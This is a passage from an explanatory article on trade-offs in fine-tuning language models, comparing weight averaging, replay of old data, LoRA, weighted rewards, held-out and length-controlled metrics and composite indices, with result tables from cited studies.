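| The same, averaged | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

All eight scores rose, as they should with a real remedy, but the gains are small. The win rates come from 805 instructions, so a rise of 1.2 points could be due to chance.

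The paper recommends an average $\alpha$ of 0.2. Under its formula, that keeps only a fifth of the change from preference training, and such a model seems unlikely to match the fully trained one's win rate. The 0.2 may instead be the weight on the original model, so anyone copying the recipe may want to test both weightings.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) averaged published models with their pretrained-only versions. They report averages that beat the chat model on both accuracy and calibration. Their fuller results for Gemma-3-12B include effects that those two scores don't measure. They used a spherical form of averaging, which gave almost the same results as the simple formula. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic text.

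| Weight on the chat model | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | IFEval | Hard maths | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

An equal mix of the pretrained and chat models beats the chat model on MMLU-Pro and halves its calibration error, but it loses 30 points on IFEval and nearly all of the safety training's effect on ToxiGen. Even a mix with only 10% of the pretrained model does 28 points worse than the chat model on ToxiGen. It is odd that such a small share has so large an effect, and a difference in how the researchers prompted the models could have contributed to it.

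Hu and colleagues argue that averaging adds no new risk because anyone can already download the pretrained model. But that doesn't rule out new risk for the users of a chatbot whose owner replaces its model with the averaged one.

Averaging the weights only once, after training, can also be too late. *ORBIT* (2026) trained language models for a search task, and the training made them lose much of their ability with ordinary text. Only methods that averaged the weights repeatedly during training kept useful performance on both search and ordinary text.

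### Mixing old data with new

Translation research offers a clear example of a remedy that improved both sides of a trade-off. In *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned general language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on sentences paired with their translations. COMET scores rose, but the models lost abilities that COMET doesn't measure on ordinary test sentences.

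Fine-tuning on sentence pairs reduced steerability, here the ability to pick the formal or informal German "you" after seeing five examples. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model chose the informal form correctly 98.2% of the time before training and 86.2% after 18,000 sentence pairs, while its German–English COMET score was still climbing. The models also got worse at technical translation from examples and at using earlier sentences to resolve ambiguous words. Larger training sets generally caused larger declines. Idioms were an exception, as their translations stayed as good or became less literal.

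Stap and colleagues tried adding ordinary documents in a single language, which resemble pretraining text. They compared three datasets: 89,000 sentence pairs, 178,000 pairs, and a mix of 89,000 pairs and 89,000 documents. The 178,000-pair set controls for the effect of adding more data.

| Training data | Average COMET | Largest loss, formal "you" | Largest loss, informal "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
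| None | 0.790 | – | – |
| 89,000 pairs | 0.809 | up to 19.8 points with pairs only | up to 11 points with pairs only |
| 178,000 pairs | 0.815 | as above | as above |
| 89,000 pairs and 89,000 documents | 0.818 | 2.5 points | 0.7 points |

The mixed data gave the best COMET score in five of six translation directions and removed most of the loss in steerability. On ambiguous words, it halved the loss for Russian and turned a loss into a gain for German. Most of the damage was therefore avoidable, at least in the one 7-billion-parameter model used for this comparison.

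Developers who fine-tune somebody else's model usually don't have its original training data, but a substitute may be enough. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that mixing in roughly similar text cut forgetting to about a third without slowing the new learning. Adding a light penalty on changes from the starting model cut it to less than a seventh, again without harming performance on the new task. A penalty ten times stronger almost eliminated forgetting but slightly reduced what the model learned.

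The model can also generate a substitute for the old data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting. Examples that the model generated without a prompt were enough to stop it forgetting the earlier tasks. Self-generated text also reduced forgetting in an experiment with ordinary language, without any stored examples of the old data.

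Lin and colleagues got less encouraging results from mixing in pretraining text. Even with up to four times as much of it as alignment data, this method did worse than weight averaging on common sense and translation, but not on reading. The added text was only about 0.1% of the original training data, so it may have contained little that exercised some abilities.

*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on synthetic texts about official medical guidelines. Using general English text for half the training data gave an unattractive trade-off. It reduced the average drop in scores on unrelated tests only from 1.9 points to 1.4, while scores fell from 69.6% to 63.8% on one test of the new material and from 66.3% to 65.6% on another.

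### Limits on which weights may change

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. A table of weights $W$ becomes

$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, full training adjusts 16.8 million values. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, LoRA adjusts 131,072, or 0.8% as many. This restricts the kinds of change that are possible, but not their size, so it doesn't guarantee that old abilities survive.

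Comparisons disagree about how much parameter-efficient fine-tuning reduces forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) tested six such methods on maths, code and image generation, and LoRA forgot least in nine of 12 settings. This shows that LoRA is a good choice among parameter-efficient methods, but it does not show that LoRA beats full training.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained small models on several tasks in turn. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, so a developer who looked only at forgetting would have chosen it, but its final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%. The fully fine-tuned models had learned so much more that they were still ahead after forgetting some of it.

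In the Brazilian experiment, the model trained with LoRA lost 6.0 points on the unrelated tests, against 1.9 with full training, and also scored lower on both tests of the new material. The experiments differ in their models, tasks and training settings, so they don't show why LoRA protected old abilities in one case and not in another. A developer has to test LoRA on the model in question.

### Weighted rewards and a curved frontier

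If a developer cares about two scores, the obvious approach is to reward both. With scores $A$ and $B$ and a fixed weight $w$ between 0 and 1, training maximises

$$wA + (1-w)B.$$

Whether training on a weighted average of two benchmark scores can find a balanced model depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose first that the frontier bulges outward, with scores $A$ and $B$ satisfying $A^2 + B^2 = 9{,}700$. The models at its ends score 90 on one benchmark and 40 on the other, while a model in the middle scores about 70 on both. With equal weights, the end models average 65 and the balanced one about 70, so training picks the balanced one.

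If the frontier instead bends inward, with $AB = 3{,}600$ between the same two ends, the balanced model scores 60 and 60, and no other model on the curve beats it on both. Its weighted average is 60 whatever the weights, while the better of the two end models always gets at least 65. A developer who adjusts $w$ would see the result jump from one extreme to the other and might conclude that no compromise exists.

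The developer could find it with a different rule, such as maximising $A$ on condition that $B$ is at least 60, or maximising the lower of the two scores. The developer could also give each user one of the two end models at random, which averages 65 on each score. This average is higher than 60, but every user would get a model that scores poorly on one of the two benchmarks.

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine four objectives in one model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, then web search, then customer service for an online shop, then following instructions. After the shop stage, its score on the AIME 2026 maths competition fell from 23.3% to 6.0%, and its search score fell from 45.2% to 14.6%. The last stage recovered only part of these losses.

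The researchers then tried several repairs. In distillation, the final model wrote answers to each task and learned from the probabilities that an earlier checkpoint, one good at that task, assigned to each token. They also fine-tuned the final model on correct answers from four specialists, and averaged the weights of the four checkpoints. Their own method trained a separate LoRA adapter for each task and used a router to choose among them.

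| Method | Maths | Search | Shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages in a row | 10.2% | 33.5% | 29.6% | 84.8% |
| Distillation | 21.3% | 45.2% | 27.7% | 84.6% |
| Specialists' answers | 22.3% | 48.3% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Averaged checkpoints | 14.8% | 39.0% | 11.8% | 74.6% |
| Separate additions | 21.0% | 49.7% | 32.9% | 85.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that combining abilities in one shared model causes persistent trade-offs. Their results support this for the specialists' answers, but only weakly for distillation. Distillation roughly doubled the maths score and raised the search score by 12 points. Its largest loss on these four tests was 1.9 points on shop tasks, where repeated runs varied by about 1.5 points. The test of averaging was also harsh, because two of the four checkpoints were from before the shop training and could do almost none of the shop tasks.

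Separate additions gave the best overall result. They avoid much of the conflict because the tasks don't have to share all their weights. But each test question clearly belonged to one of the four areas, and a single specialist may not be suited to a customer message that asks for both a calculation and a refund.

### Metrics kept out of training

Better measurement can stop developers from mistaking a trade-off for an improvement, though it can't repair the model. One safeguard is a held-out metric, which developers never use as a reward or to select data. In the experiment with medical criteria, falling grades from a separate judge gave a reason to stop training that the reward didn't. The translation experiments showed that this safeguard has limits, because a held-out metric that shares the training metric's errors may rise along with it. Corrections for such interference have had modest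 results.

A held-out metric also loses its independence once developers use it to choose between checkpoints, because the winning score is partly due to luck. OpenAI did this to a mild degree when it chose $\gamma$ by scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. The usual precaution is to choose the model with one held-out test and measure it with another that nobody has looked at.

Developers also need to check that the extra metric works on the models they have trained. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on several harmless tasks, then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. After training on multiple-choice science questions, some models answered the requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, an automatic safety judge, rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe.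 A developer would have mistaken the models' inability to answer in sentences for a safety failure.

Even with models trained on general instructions, where such replies were unlikely, a judge that checked for harmful content and one that checked for refusals didn't agree well. The choice of safety benchmark could also change the conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend measuring performance on the intended task and the coherence of the answers alongside safety.

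### Several scores, with their uncertainty

Reporting several scores makes it harder to miss a loss. The Gemma average scored better than the chat model on MMLU-Pro and calibration, and its losses in instruction following and safety showed up only in the wider set of tests. Error bars help readers tell such losses from noise.

More scores also produce more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 95% confidence level on an unchanged model, the chance that at least one shows a significant change is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A stricter threshold for each test reduces false alarms but makes real losses easier to miss.

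Developers can exploit this kind of reporting too, by leaving out tests on which the model did badly or using so few questions that hardly any drop would be statistically significant. "No significant loss" on 100 questions is compatible with a loss of ten points. A stricter standard requires developers to name the tests and the largest acceptable loss beforehand, then show that the whole confidence interval for the loss stays within that limit.

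### Win rates corrected for length

Since many judges prefer longer answers, a model can raise its win rate by writing more. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. In simplified form, a statistical model predicts the judge's choices from

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + b\,\Delta),$$

where $q$ represents the quality of the model's answers, $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $b$ is the effect of length on the judge. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the corrected rate. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, so that $q + b\,\Delta = 0.41$. If length contributes 0.5 of that, $q$ is about −0.09 and the corrected win rate is 48%. The model's lead came from its longer answers.

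"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" (2024) reported that correcting for answer length raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the correction removes a fault of the automatic judge. But Arena visitors also favour verbose answers, so agreement with them can't show that the corrected score measures usefulness.

The correction also adjusts only for length, so a model can still gain from headings, flattery or a confident tone. When Mistral was trained on the easiest preference pairs, its length-corrected win rate rose but its school maths score fell. When a question needs a long answer, the correction may remove credit that the model deserves.

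### Whether a composite index solves the problem

A composite index, which averages several benchmarks, is usually harder to exploit than a single test. In the translation experiments, choosing outputs by a weighted mix of metrics produced much better expert ratings than choosing by one metric alone. Critics correctly object that a composite is still one number, which developers can optimise like any other.

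An average can hide many small losses behind one large gain. If one of ten scores rises by 15 points and the other nine each fall by 1, the average rises by 0.6. Optimising a composite score may also fail to improve results on tests it omits, as happened when researchers selected pretraining data for the Core benchmarks.

Results from Hu and colleagues for Gemma-3-12B show that the choice of components in an index can reverse the conclusion. The first index below combines MMLU-Pro, the science test GPQA and BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems. The second adds IFEval and hard maths.

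| Index | Chat model | Equal average of weights |
|---|---|---|
| BBH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| The same three, IFEval and hard maths | 53.9 | 46.3 |

A developer eventually has to decide whether to release a model. An index can help if its components and weights are public and fixed in advance. Minimum scores on the most important components would prevent the average from hiding a serious loss. With a minimum of 80 on ToxiGen, for instance, the equal mix would fail regardless of its index score, although developers would then have a reason to train for that test as well.
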